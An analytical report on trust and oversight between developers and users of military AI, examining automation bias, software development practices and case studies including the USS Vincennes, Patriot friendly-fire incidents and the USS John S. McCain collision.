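# Trust between the programmers and end users of military AI, and the design of oversight

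## Who builds and who uses military AI, and what trust between them means

Military AI is software that does jobs such as spotting vehicles in drone video, ranking possible targets, flying aircraft or drafting plans. Most of it now uses machine learning, so it learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One group builds it, another fits it into an armed force and a third uses it, and each depends on work by the others that it can seldom check. Most of the public evidence on how this arrangement works is American, and it may not apply to forces with different laws and ways of buying weapons.

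### The people and the systems

In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) sort the people who build and use military AI by function, because the same job title can appear in more than one group. Developers, such as software engineers and data scientists, create the system. Integrators, who include project managers, lawyers and specialists in how people handle machines, fit it to the force's existing equipment, procedures and decisions. End users act on what the system produces. Because the article deals with decisions to go to war, its end users are politicians, senior officers and their advisers. In a fighting unit, the end user is more often an operator, who works the system directly, or a commander, who makes decisions based on its output.

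Developers and end users have little knowledge in common. A developer knows which data went into the system and how it scored in tests, but often has little or no training in politics or military activity. An end user knows the opponent, the mission and the rules, but often has almost no technical training. Integrators need a working knowledge of both fields, though they usually know less about each than the specialists do. They may also lack the rank to insist on anything. Müller and colleagues point out that a politician or general can overrule or fire them.

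The systems differ as much as the people do, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics fail to distinguish between them. Target recognition software picks out tanks, aircraft or people in images and other sensor data. The main worry is that it will make errors on anything unlike its training examples. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make a cinema film little more than nine hours long, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill vehicle crews. This comparison is rough, because well-chosen stills differ from each other far more than neighbouring frames of a film do.

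A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. Some only sort intelligence, while others, such as Israel's Lavender, propose whom or what to attack. Israeli intelligence analysts told reporters that Lavender scores individuals on their phone and messaging patterns, social media links and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible killing. Israel says that a human operator must approve any lethal action. Besides the risk of error, decision-support systems carry the risk that the person approving their recommendations will stop judging them.

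Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human input. Simple ones, such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters, have existed for decades. Newer designs include collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that fly alongside a piloted fighter and take broad orders from its pilot. The pilot may end up in charge of more of these jets than one person can keep track of.

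Companies developed general-purpose language models mainly for civilian customers, but the models are now used in combat. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. It used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting and planning platform. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, as reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). An analyst who doubts Maven's output presumably now has fewer other systems to check it against.

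### Trust, trustworthiness and three relations

Testers have to distinguish trustworthiness from trust, though everyday speech blurs them. Trustworthiness is how far a system or a group deserves reliance for a given task, while trust is a state of mind in the person who relies on it. Razin and Alexander (2024) draw this distinction in *Developing AI Trust* for the people who test American weapons, and add that trustworthiness varies with the user's goals, the surroundings and the level of risk. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) imagines a highly lethal attack drone that a regular unit at war with a comparable army might find very trustworthy, but a peacekeeping force might find deeply untrustworthy. Calling a system trustworthy is therefore incomplete without the operating context: the place, time, opponent, data, rules and purpose of its use.

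Trust is calibrated when reliance rises and falls with the system's actual performance on the task. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how trust can be miscalibrated. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to wait for one, when other evidence should prevail. It leads people to follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when that advice is better. For instance, people continue to prefer human forecasts in tasks where algorithms generally forecast better.

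End users of military AI have to trust its developers as well as the machine, because users who cannot inspect the software must rely on what the developers say about its tests and limits. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) therefore expect that as applications mature, the object of trust will be the system and its provider together. There are also moral and commercial reasons to keep the provider in view. Users who credit a machine with intentions may come to hold it responsible for its actions, and *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) warns that this lets developers deny a responsibility that is theirs. Razin and Alexander observe that vendors gain from as much trust as possible, whether or not the product has earned it.

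Developers have to trust people to use the system as intended. Müller and colleagues note that users may try to game a system or use it for other purposes, even when its developers built it responsibly for a few limited uses.

In an invented case, all of these relations fail at once. A company sells an army a program that marks armoured vehicles in drone video. The program learned from summer footage of a desert, but the army uses it in a snowy farming region. Engineers call this difference between training data and the data a system receives in use "distribution shift". An operator who saw the program score perfectly in the desert believes it when it marks snow-covered tractors as armoured vehicles. The company's brochure had promised good results in all weathers, based on simulated snow. When the operators find this out, they stop trusting the company altogether and also switch off its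 mine detector, which works. The developers had meant the program to warn convoys and had assumed that somebody would look at each vehicle before anyone acted, but a staff officer has connected its marks directly to the list of artillery targets.

### Why misplaced trust costs more in war

Soldiers who doubt an AI tool usually have very little time to check it, as Wood stresses, and often have no way to ask anyone outside for help, unlike a driver who doubts a navigation app and can pull over to look at a map. Speed is also a large part of what AI offers soldiers, so using it leaves them even less time to check it. At a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

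Overreliance on automation has already killed people on the user's own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries of the highly automated Patriot air and missile defence system mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. Investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" (quoted in Konaev and colleagues). According to Razin and Alexander, the crews had the time and means to recheck the tracks and stop the engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it.

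A system that works exactly as specified can still endanger civilians. Wood describes one that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them without accounting for bystanders. Its record of hits would lead an operator to trust it, but the law of war would still forbid many of those strikes, because it bars attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain.

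Disuse is less visible, since nobody investigates a warning that a squad ignored. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has tested AI that sends reconnaissance to infantry squads on handheld devices, and Konaev and colleagues point out that soldiers who distrust this information will not act on it, however good it is. The US Air Force has the same problem on a larger scale. Its plans rely on AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own, and Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with these agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

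### What trust in a machine can mean

It is disputed whether soldiers can trust an autonomous weapon in the way they trust each other. Roff and Danks (2018) doubt it in *Trust but Verify*, and their slides on the same question, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, set out the argument. "Thin" trust means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, and it is all that anyone needs from a rifle or a truck. "Thick" trust means knowing why someone acts, and so being able to guess what they will do in situations they haven't trained for. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation. A weapon that adapts and makes its own plans undermines thin trust because it behaves in new ways even in familiar conditions, and it cannot support thick trust because it has no human-like beliefs or reasons. More autonomy therefore brings less trust,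 at least in the near term.

Roff and Danks see three possible solutions and suspect that all may be necessary. The first is to give each system a specialist handler, like a dog handler. The second is to have the system train alongside the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The third is to develop and buy the weapons in a way that leaves everyone involved understanding them. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, has since made a similar point about joint training, saying that simulations and exercises will be key to operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*.

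In Britain the proposals have become more administrative. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card made with the defence ministry's research laboratory, presents them as better training, transparent design and continuous evaluation, and matches each to a requirement in JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI. This version omits the handler, and with it the idea that somebody should come to know one particular system well.

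Wood returns the focus to the handler and does not require the handler to know why the system acts as it does. Wood argues that trust comes from familiarity. People trust each other without seeing into each other's minds, and dog owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. An opaque system that performs well across many test conditions can earn a reputation for being capable and reliable, and one that holds back whenever the target is unclear can even be seen as ethical. Calling the human a handler also keeps responsibility with the person who deploys the system.

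The argument is weakest on what familiarity provides. Wood concedes that an owner's trust may not lead to accurate predictions, which also require some technical knowledge. Experiments on reliance have found that long acquaintance can make people complacent. Unlike a dog, a weapon can start behaving differently overnight after a software update, which leaves the handler's sense of it out of date.

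Engineers speak of trust, which allows for some uncertainty about what the system will do, while lawyers and diplomats tend to speak of control. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, McFarland finds the idea of trust almost absent from international talks on autonomous weapons. To describe the engineers' view, McFarland borrows a model of trust as a contract. The user needs the system to do a specific thing in specific circumstances, such as telling a military target from a civilian one, and the user's trust is warranted if the system can reliably do this. Control might substitute for trust, so that more of one means less of the other, or the two might reinforce each other.

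McFarland proposes a division of labour. Law would set the outer limits without specifying how the system meets them, and designers would make sure that operators never have to trust the system beyond those limits. A rule might confine a munition to a stated area for half an hour, and the operator would trust it to search as designed within those bounds. The scheme works only if lawyers can state the limits in terms that a machine can reliably apply. Limits on area and time easily meet this condition, but a limit that requires judging whether harm to civilians is excessive does not.

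Balis and O'Neill think there has been too much reliance on human control, and they call the insistence on it "no longer an adequate response". This control is usually described as keeping a person in the loop, where they must approve each action, or on the loop, where they watch and can intervene. Missile and cyber defence already move faster than people can. In other systems, algorithms filter the information before a person sees it, so a label such as "decision support" can create an illusion of human choice. After the loss of the Tornado, the Americans put people back into part of the Patriot's firing decision, but the system still shot down another friendly aircraft. Balis and O'Neill want armed forces to build trust in a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and above all to reform the organisation around it, from headquarters to careers.

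Balis and O'Neill's paper builds on work by QinetiQ, a defence technology company with a commercial stake in adoption, and its argument implies more than they need it to. If a commander cannot control a decision because software chose what to display, they also cannot tell from the display whether to trust the software. Evidence for calibrating trust has to come from elsewhere, chiefly testing, and Balis and O'Neill themselves say the traditional approach to testing needs a rethink.

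### Whose definition counts

When professions within a defence ministry disagree about what makes AI "trustworthy", they also disagree about how to spend money. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, predicts what each profession at the Pentagon would buy if its definition prevailed. Engineers would pay for laboratory verification and protection against tampering, and get secure but brittle systems. Lawyers and compliance officers would pay for explainability and human approval steps, which help to assign blame afterwards. Operators would pay for usable interfaces, repeated field trials and software that keeps working when communications fail.

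Plummer, a former Army officer now at an advocacy group, wants the operators' definition of trust to prevail. Under the proposal, Congress would require an assessment of operator trust before production or fielding, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would settle conflicts between the definitions. The Pentagon renamed that officer's organisation the Super Intelligence Office on November 18, 2026, according to Soldier Systems (2026). The proposal responds to a real gap, since by Plummer's account AI programmes can pass most major reviews without meaningful input from operators.

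A force needs the trust of the public and allied governments as well as its operators, according to *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), and Razin and Alexander hold that each audience needs its own kind of evidence. Plummer's test questions cover poor networks, mental workload, ease of integration and whether the system fails gracefully, but not harm to civilians. A gate that measures operators' confidence also measures trust, and can pass a system that has not earned it. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, would probably have rated their system highly.

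## How developers lose touch with operators while a system is being built

The Patriot crews of 2003 relied on software that its maker, Raytheon, had been modernising since 1985, and by the time crews could try it, they could change little about it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2025) argues that accidents with military software often start this way, years before anyone makes a mistake in battle. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls this software development lifecycle theory and tests it on three American accidents and one success.

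### Fixed requirements and late feedback

The Pentagon has traditionally bought software through waterfall development, a fixed sequence in which officials specify what the system must do and a contractor then designs, writes, tests and delivers it. Nobody expects to return to an earlier stage, and operators give feedback mainly in the tests near the end. A 2010 National Research Council report, which Ding quotes, found that in the Pentagon's information technology projects "end-user participation often is too little and too late". Contractors further separate programmers from operators, because they add steps between the two and work to different standards of performance and reliability. In iterative development, the alternative to waterfall, programmers build in short cycles and revise each version after users have tried it.

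Bad interfaces are the most visible result. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, ran user tests on an early Patriot control panel. He told Ding that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. Hawley later wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

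Late feedback also leaves hazards undiscovered, since programmers who don't know how soldiers will use a system cannot tell which faults will matter. Before the 1991 Dhahran failure, for instance, specialists knew that a Patriot computer lost precision over long runs, but they did not expect crews to go so long without a restart. Testing reveals other hazards, but by then the contractor has built everything else around the faulty design. Changing it would be slow and expensive, so the hazards stay in the system and operators have to cope with them.

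Ding cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety are made in the concept stage, before anyone writes code. The figure goes back to 1984 work on military aircraft, so it is weak evidence about modern software. The theory is more persuasive on why waterfall development survives. Large defence contractors hold lucrative contracts built on it and could lose work to more flexible competitors, and many senior procurement officials learned procurement under it.

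### Two older explanations

Scholars have usually explained military accidents in other ways. In a 1984 book, Charles Perrow set out normal accidents theory, which attributes accidents to systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Such systems need central control to manage the tight coupling and discretion on the spot to handle the complexity. No organisation can fully provide both, so some accidents are unavoidable.

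Supporters of high reliability organizations theory are more hopeful. They have studied American aircraft carriers and submarines whose crews handle dangerous technology with very few accidents. They attribute this safety record to habits such as deferring to experienced operators, learning from failures and letting experts depart from procedure when necessary.

Ding objects that both theories cover only the period after a military force receives the system. This is slightly unfair to normal accidents theory, since designers make a system complex and tightly coupled. Ding answers that the theory starts from these features without explaining how they arose.

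Investigators would look for different evidence under each theory. Normal accidents theory predicts a surprising interaction between parts of the system, and high reliability theory predicts poor training or a weak safety culture. Ding expects a problem that somebody had noticed, or easily could have, but that the development process didn't fix. Other writers had already explained the three accidents by complexity or poor training, which makes them a harder test for a new theory.

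### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. The crew mistook the Airbus, which was climbing on its usual route to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and can automate much of the response, measured the plane's altitude correctly throughout.

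Aegis did not show whether that altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the prime contractor, RCA, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and in the mid-1970s he pushed for a rate-of-change indicator. RCA's managers refused. Jaffe conceded to Ding that some of their reasons were valid: the screen had little room, more data could overload operators, and the shape of the radar beam could have muddled the calculation. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Jaffe saw this as the root of the problem, because the naval officers who advised RCA had no experience operating such systems. They discussed the requirements document with the company in a single meeting of a few hours.

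Realistic trials might still have exposed the weakness, but General Accounting Office auditors reviewing weapons tests found that crews in Aegis trials could work out roughly when and from where the mock attacks would come. The auditors finished their interviews in March 1988, before the airliner was shot down, so hindsight did not shape what they heard.

Aegis may also have confused the crew by changing the airliner's label. The system gives each radar contact a four-digit track number, and the Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which shared data with the Vincennes over a radio link, entered the same plane as 4131. Aegis recognised the duplicate and adopted 4131 without alerting anyone. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, argues that another ship then gave 4474 to a distant American A-6 attack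 aircraft that was descending. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the old number and read out the wrong aircraft's data.

Much of this account comes from Rogers, who had an obvious interest in it, but the ship's recordings partly support it. The timeline in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that about two minutes before the launch, somebody called up track number 4474. The console showed an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, though the airliner's highest recorded speed was 385. The investigators ruled out a mix-up over the link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but Dotterway's argument concerns 4474. Still, a single reading cannot show that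 the A-6 was descending.

Supporters of normal accidents theory can point to the reused number as a freak interaction. Ding replies that a system that changes its labels should obviously notify its operators, and that designers could have foreseen the risk. There is also support for high reliability theory, since the crew had little experience of Aegis under stress and one senior officer reportedly used a screen to hold sticky notes. The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but that decision was easier because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the plane was not heading for it.

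### Whether the crew rejected a correct answer

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) draw almost the opposite lesson from the Vincennes. Their paper compares how West Point cadets and civilians respond to advice from algorithms, and it mentions the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If so, a better display might have helped little, because the crew could have rejected that too.

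The official record contradicts the main claim. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of the Department of Defense report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". One of the ship's operators entered the plane as "unknown, assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14. Aegis had not identified the plane as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

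The F-14 label came from an instrument. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. The airliner sent a code of a type that both civil and military aircraft use for its whole flight, but one operator's query box briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The box did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so it kept querying the area around the airfield and probably picked up a military plane on the ground. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the box follow the selected track. Ding doesn't use this episode, though it fits the theory at least as well as the missing altitude indicator does.

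Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew had correct data and acted against it. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats did not check the readout on his console before passing on shouted reports that the plane was descending. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The investigators suspected that stress had led sailors who already believed the plane was an F-14 to distort the evidence to fit that belief. They also thought it possible that one sailor had misread the plane's decreasing range as its altitude.

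The inquiry mostly supports Ding on the interface. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time, and Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider this. Crowe wanted the screens to display "ascending" or "descending", which is close to what Jaffe had requested more than a decade before.

It is much less clear that such a display would have saved the airliner. The reports of descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that altitude would have been decisive. Crowe also thought the crew would have treated the plane as hostile even without the F-14 label. If he was right on both points, no single change to the equipment would have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

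### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In Iraq, the Patriot shot down a Tornado on March 23, killing its two crew, and an F/A-18 about a week later, killing its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar but hurt nobody.

Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counts two and gives a rate of 18 percent. Ding's third incident is probably the one involving an F-16, at which the Patriot never fired. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 engagements, and two in 11 is 18 percent.

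The design decision at issue was how the software distinguished friends from enemies. It mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Operational testers had already found that the Patriot could make this mistake, but nobody corrected it or included it in the crews' training. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed badly in exercises. Ding quotes the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, which "remains puzzled" that this poor performance had never led to a robust fix. According to Ding, the reason is that Raytheon built the upgrades to meet performance requirements and left operators to deal with the remaining errors. Nobody tested whether operators could do so until the basic design was too far along to change.

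A simpler explanation may be that the Army got what it had asked for. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that since 1991 the Pentagon had invested $3 billion in making the Patriot better at tracking and destroying ballistic missiles. The article also quotes a complaint that telling friend from foe "clearly was not a priority in the development of this equipment". Consulting Patriot crews earlier would not necessarily have changed that, because the people in most danger were pilots, many of them from other services or countries, rather than the system's users. Pilots feared flying near Patriots, whose radars often locked on to them.

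Normal accidents theory explains the F/A-18 case best. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false track of a ballistic missile, which designers would have struggled to foresee. But false tracks played no part in the loss of the Tornado or in the F-16 incident, which both involved weaknesses that crews and pilots knew well.

In high reliability theory, the explanation is that the crews were inexperienced and relied too heavily on automation. Ding doubts that better crews would have prevented much, since British investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and the faulty identification gave them little information. Razin and Alexander are more critical of the crews. A minute may be long enough to query a track, but probably only for people trained to doubt the system.

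Several causes had nothing to do with Raytheon's relations with operators. The Register (2004), citing the British findings, reported that the Tornado's identification equipment failed and that the battery lacked equipment that could have helped its crew recognise the aircraft. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board criticised the Pentagon for giving the Patriot too much autonomy and for failing to combine its radar picture with data from other sensors. Even Hawley, Ding's main source, attributes the crews' poor performance to trainers and unit commanders as well as engineers.

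### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near the Strait of Malacca and hit the oil tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died in the Navy's deadliest accident in four decades. Northrop Grumman had supplied the ship's navigation system under a contract that the Navy announced in 2008. The system had touch screens for steering and no mechanical throttles. About an hour before the collision, the captain had switched it to its backup mode, which let several stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

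The Navy had its own experts in how people use equipment, but those who modernised the system did not consult them. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and they ignored fault warnings because the displays were so hard to read. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision, and they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced that Northrop Grumman would simplify the screens and add physical throttles. Ding sees no evidence that the redesign will draw on users' views. That seems too harsh, since the crews had asked for throttles.

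Complexity partly explains this accident, since the system could transfer control of each propeller separately between stations and the ship was in one of the world's busiest waterways. But the difficulty was foreseeable, because replacing throttles with touch screens went against the Pentagon's own design standards.

Of the three accidents, the McCain's fits high reliability theory best. The crew was short of staff and had too little training on the system, and the safety board found those on the bridge "acutely fatigued". But Ding points out that the manuals were so poor that even a rested, well-trained crew would have struggled. The captain's behaviour also counts against the theory. He had grown used to the backup mode, which removed safeguards, partly because he could not understand some automated functions during sea trials. High reliability theorists usually admire experienced people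 who depart from procedure, but in this case doing so made the ship more dangerous.

### The Kabul airlift, 2021

Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. American planners directed 2,627 flights, scheduling arrivals and departures with a tool from Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that builds in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. Kessel Run had replaced a programme that Lockheed Martin won in 2006 and that still had little contact with users a decade later.

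The tool was not built for so many flights, and it began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the programmers had made several fixes based on feedback from staff in the air operations centre. They tried out each change in a separate copy of the system, while liaison officers, some of them on the ground, told them what users needed most urgently. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, believes this would have been impossible if users had first seen the software as a finished product.

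Ding thinks neither older theory would have predicted the outcome. The operation was too short and chaotic for the patient learning that high reliability theorists describe. It also pushed a complicated system beyond its limits, which normal accidents theorists would expect to end badly.

This is good evidence that iterative development speeds up repairs, but it shows little about accidents. It covers one mission, and the praise comes largely from people who built the software or commanded the operation. The stakes were also lower, as Ding acknowledges. A bad schedule might have sent a plane up without refuelling support and forced it to land somewhere that would not take its passengers, whereas a Patriot crew had a minute to avoid killing an ally. Unlike the earlier programmes, Kessel Run was also part of the Air Force, so its speed may have come as much from having programmers inside the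 service as from how they worked.

### How much the cases prove

All four cases are American because Ding could get interviews and archives in the United States. Ding thinks the theory applies to other armed forces, but none of the cases covers a military that buys its software differently from the American one.

The choice of accidents is a bigger problem, because if most American military software came from waterfall development, so did the software on all the ships that did not shoot down an airliner or hit a tanker. The theory can explain why those systems were hazardous, but it cannot explain without the rival theories why one crew had an accident and others with the same equipment did not. Showing that waterfall development raises the accident rate would require comparing many systems built with and without it over years of use.

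Because each accident had several causes, Ding sets a strict standard. Strong evidence would be a known fault that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex and could not have been cured by training. The Patriot's confusion of aircraft with anti-radiation missiles comes closest, but it doesn't meet the training condition. Nobody had told the crews about the fault, and a warning might have saved the Tornado even with the software unchanged. It is easier to accept Ding's more modest claim that poor development creates the confusing and unforgiving systems that crews then fail to manage.

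None of the three systems in the accidents used modern machine learning. Ding argues that AI is still software and that its novelty should not distract from old problems. This is convincing for interfaces, since somebody has to read an AI system's output too, but less convincing for hidden faults. A programmer who learned that Aegis changed track numbers could have added an alert. When a system has learned from data, however, the fault may lie in which examples it saw, and a developer can learn from an operator's complaint that something is wrong but not where. Fixing it may require new data and retraining, which may introduce faults elsewhere.

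### What iterative development can fix, and whether the Pentagon has adopted it

Iterative development should help most with problems that users notice as soon as they use a system. A few days of testing with sailors would probably have raised doubts about the McCain's touch screens. Iterative development also makes known faults easier to fix, because programmers expect to revise their work and have not yet built the rest of the system on top of it.

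Iterative development helps less with rare events. Users cannot report problems they have never seen, and air defence crews seldom fire at real targets. Ding cites work by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in real use, so even frequent trials can mislead. Iteration also does nothing for tired or badly trained crews. Some Pentagon project managers defend waterfall development by arguing that strict requirements make software safer. Ding rejects this as a general rule but accepts that continuous delivery without fixed specifications may be wrong for systems such as nuclear command and control.

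The Pentagon has endorsed iterative methods for years, usually for efficiency rather than safety. When Ding was writing, it was moving major combat systems, including Aegis, towards more continuous development. But an assessment by the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the Pentagon funds, found a significant mismatch between the Pentagon's enthusiasm for these methods and its use of them. Policy went further in March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to prefer its Software Acquisition Pathway, a way of buying that relies on short cycles and regular deliveries to users. Ding's account of contractors' incentives gives reason to doubt that every programme will comply. Plummer was still complaining in 2025 that operators had too little say.

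Buying from commercial technology companies could help, because many of them have long experience of iterative development, but most of their feedback comes from civilian customers. Ding warns that the cost of building military users' feedback into off-the-shelf products may be prohibitive. A general-purpose language model may reach a military headquarters after many rounds of revision without any soldier having tried it.

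## What goes wrong when a system lacks the context of its use

Developers who seldom meet operators have to guess how operators will use a system, and they build those guesses into it. If the guesses are wrong, the system can fail even though every part works as designed. In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Denning and Arquilla (2022) call it the context problem when people use a machine in a setting other than the one its designers built or trained it for.

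The difficulty is older than machine learning. In the late 1970s programmers began writing expert systems, which applied rules gathered from human specialists. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that such programs would never match the specialists, who can often state a rule but cannot explain how they know when it is relevant. Neural networks learn their own rules from data, but the rules stay fixed once training ends, and retraining takes too long to help during an operation. Denning and Arquilla add that a network cannot detect that it is in the wrong setting, so it cannot warn the user. Much of the missing knowledge is what philosophers call the "background of obviousness", things so familiar that nobody writes them down.

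Denning and Arquilla's main military example is weaker than their argument. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, an American drone strike killed an innocent family. Denning and Arquilla write that an algorithm had tagged the family's car as a likely suicide bomber, and that the operator had doubts but no time to resolve them. They cite no source for the algorithm's role. Other failures are better documented, with records of what the system lacked, who knew it and why that knowledge did not inform the decision.

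### Conditions of use: the Patriot at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the nearby air base but never engaged the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO) traced the failure to a rounding error.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be, the computer had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, the digits of 0.1 never end, just as those of one third never end in decimal. The registers held only 24 bits, so the computer cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second it counted.

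The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second. An error of 0.000000095 seconds in each tenth adds up to about 0.34 seconds; GAO's figure is 0.3433. A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, so it travels about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table gives an error of 687 metres, which implies a speed nearer 2,000 metres per second.

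An error of that size could make the Patriot search the wrong part of the sky. After the radar first detected something like a Scud, the computer calculated a "range gate", the area where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. The Army office that maintained the software said that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. Israeli crews had recorded a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. Since the error grew steadily with time, the system would become useless after about 20 hours, and the one at Dhahran had been running for five times as long.

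The fault would hardly have mattered in the war the designers had planned for. They had built the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours, the same rounding error would have displaced the gate by about nine metres for a target at that speed. In the Gulf, the Army kept batteries in fixed positions and used them against missiles that flew more than twice as fast, and both changes made the error larger.

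Two weeks before the attack, the Army had most of the information it needed. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but the Israelis used them, and the software office received the Israeli data on February 11. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on February 16.

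On February 21 the office warned users that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting. It did not specify a time, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The crews knew how long their battery had been on, but not how long was too long. If someone had told them the limit was 20 hours, they could have fixed the problem by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

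### Changed surroundings

Distribution shift is easiest to picture when objects look different from those in the training data, as with the snow-covered tractors in the earlier invented case. It can also cause harm when each kind of object looks the same but becomes more or less common.

A hypothetical detector flags military vehicles in drone video. It flags 90 percent of military vehicles (its sensitivity) and ignores 95 percent of civilian ones (its specificity). An army first uses it near the front, where 20 percent of vehicles are military, and then over a town where 1 percent are. The last row of the table adds bad weather, which in this example cuts sensitivity to 60 percent and specificity to 90 percent.

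| Setting, with 10,000 vehicles in each | Military vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| Town | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Town in snow | 100 | 60 | 990 | 6% |

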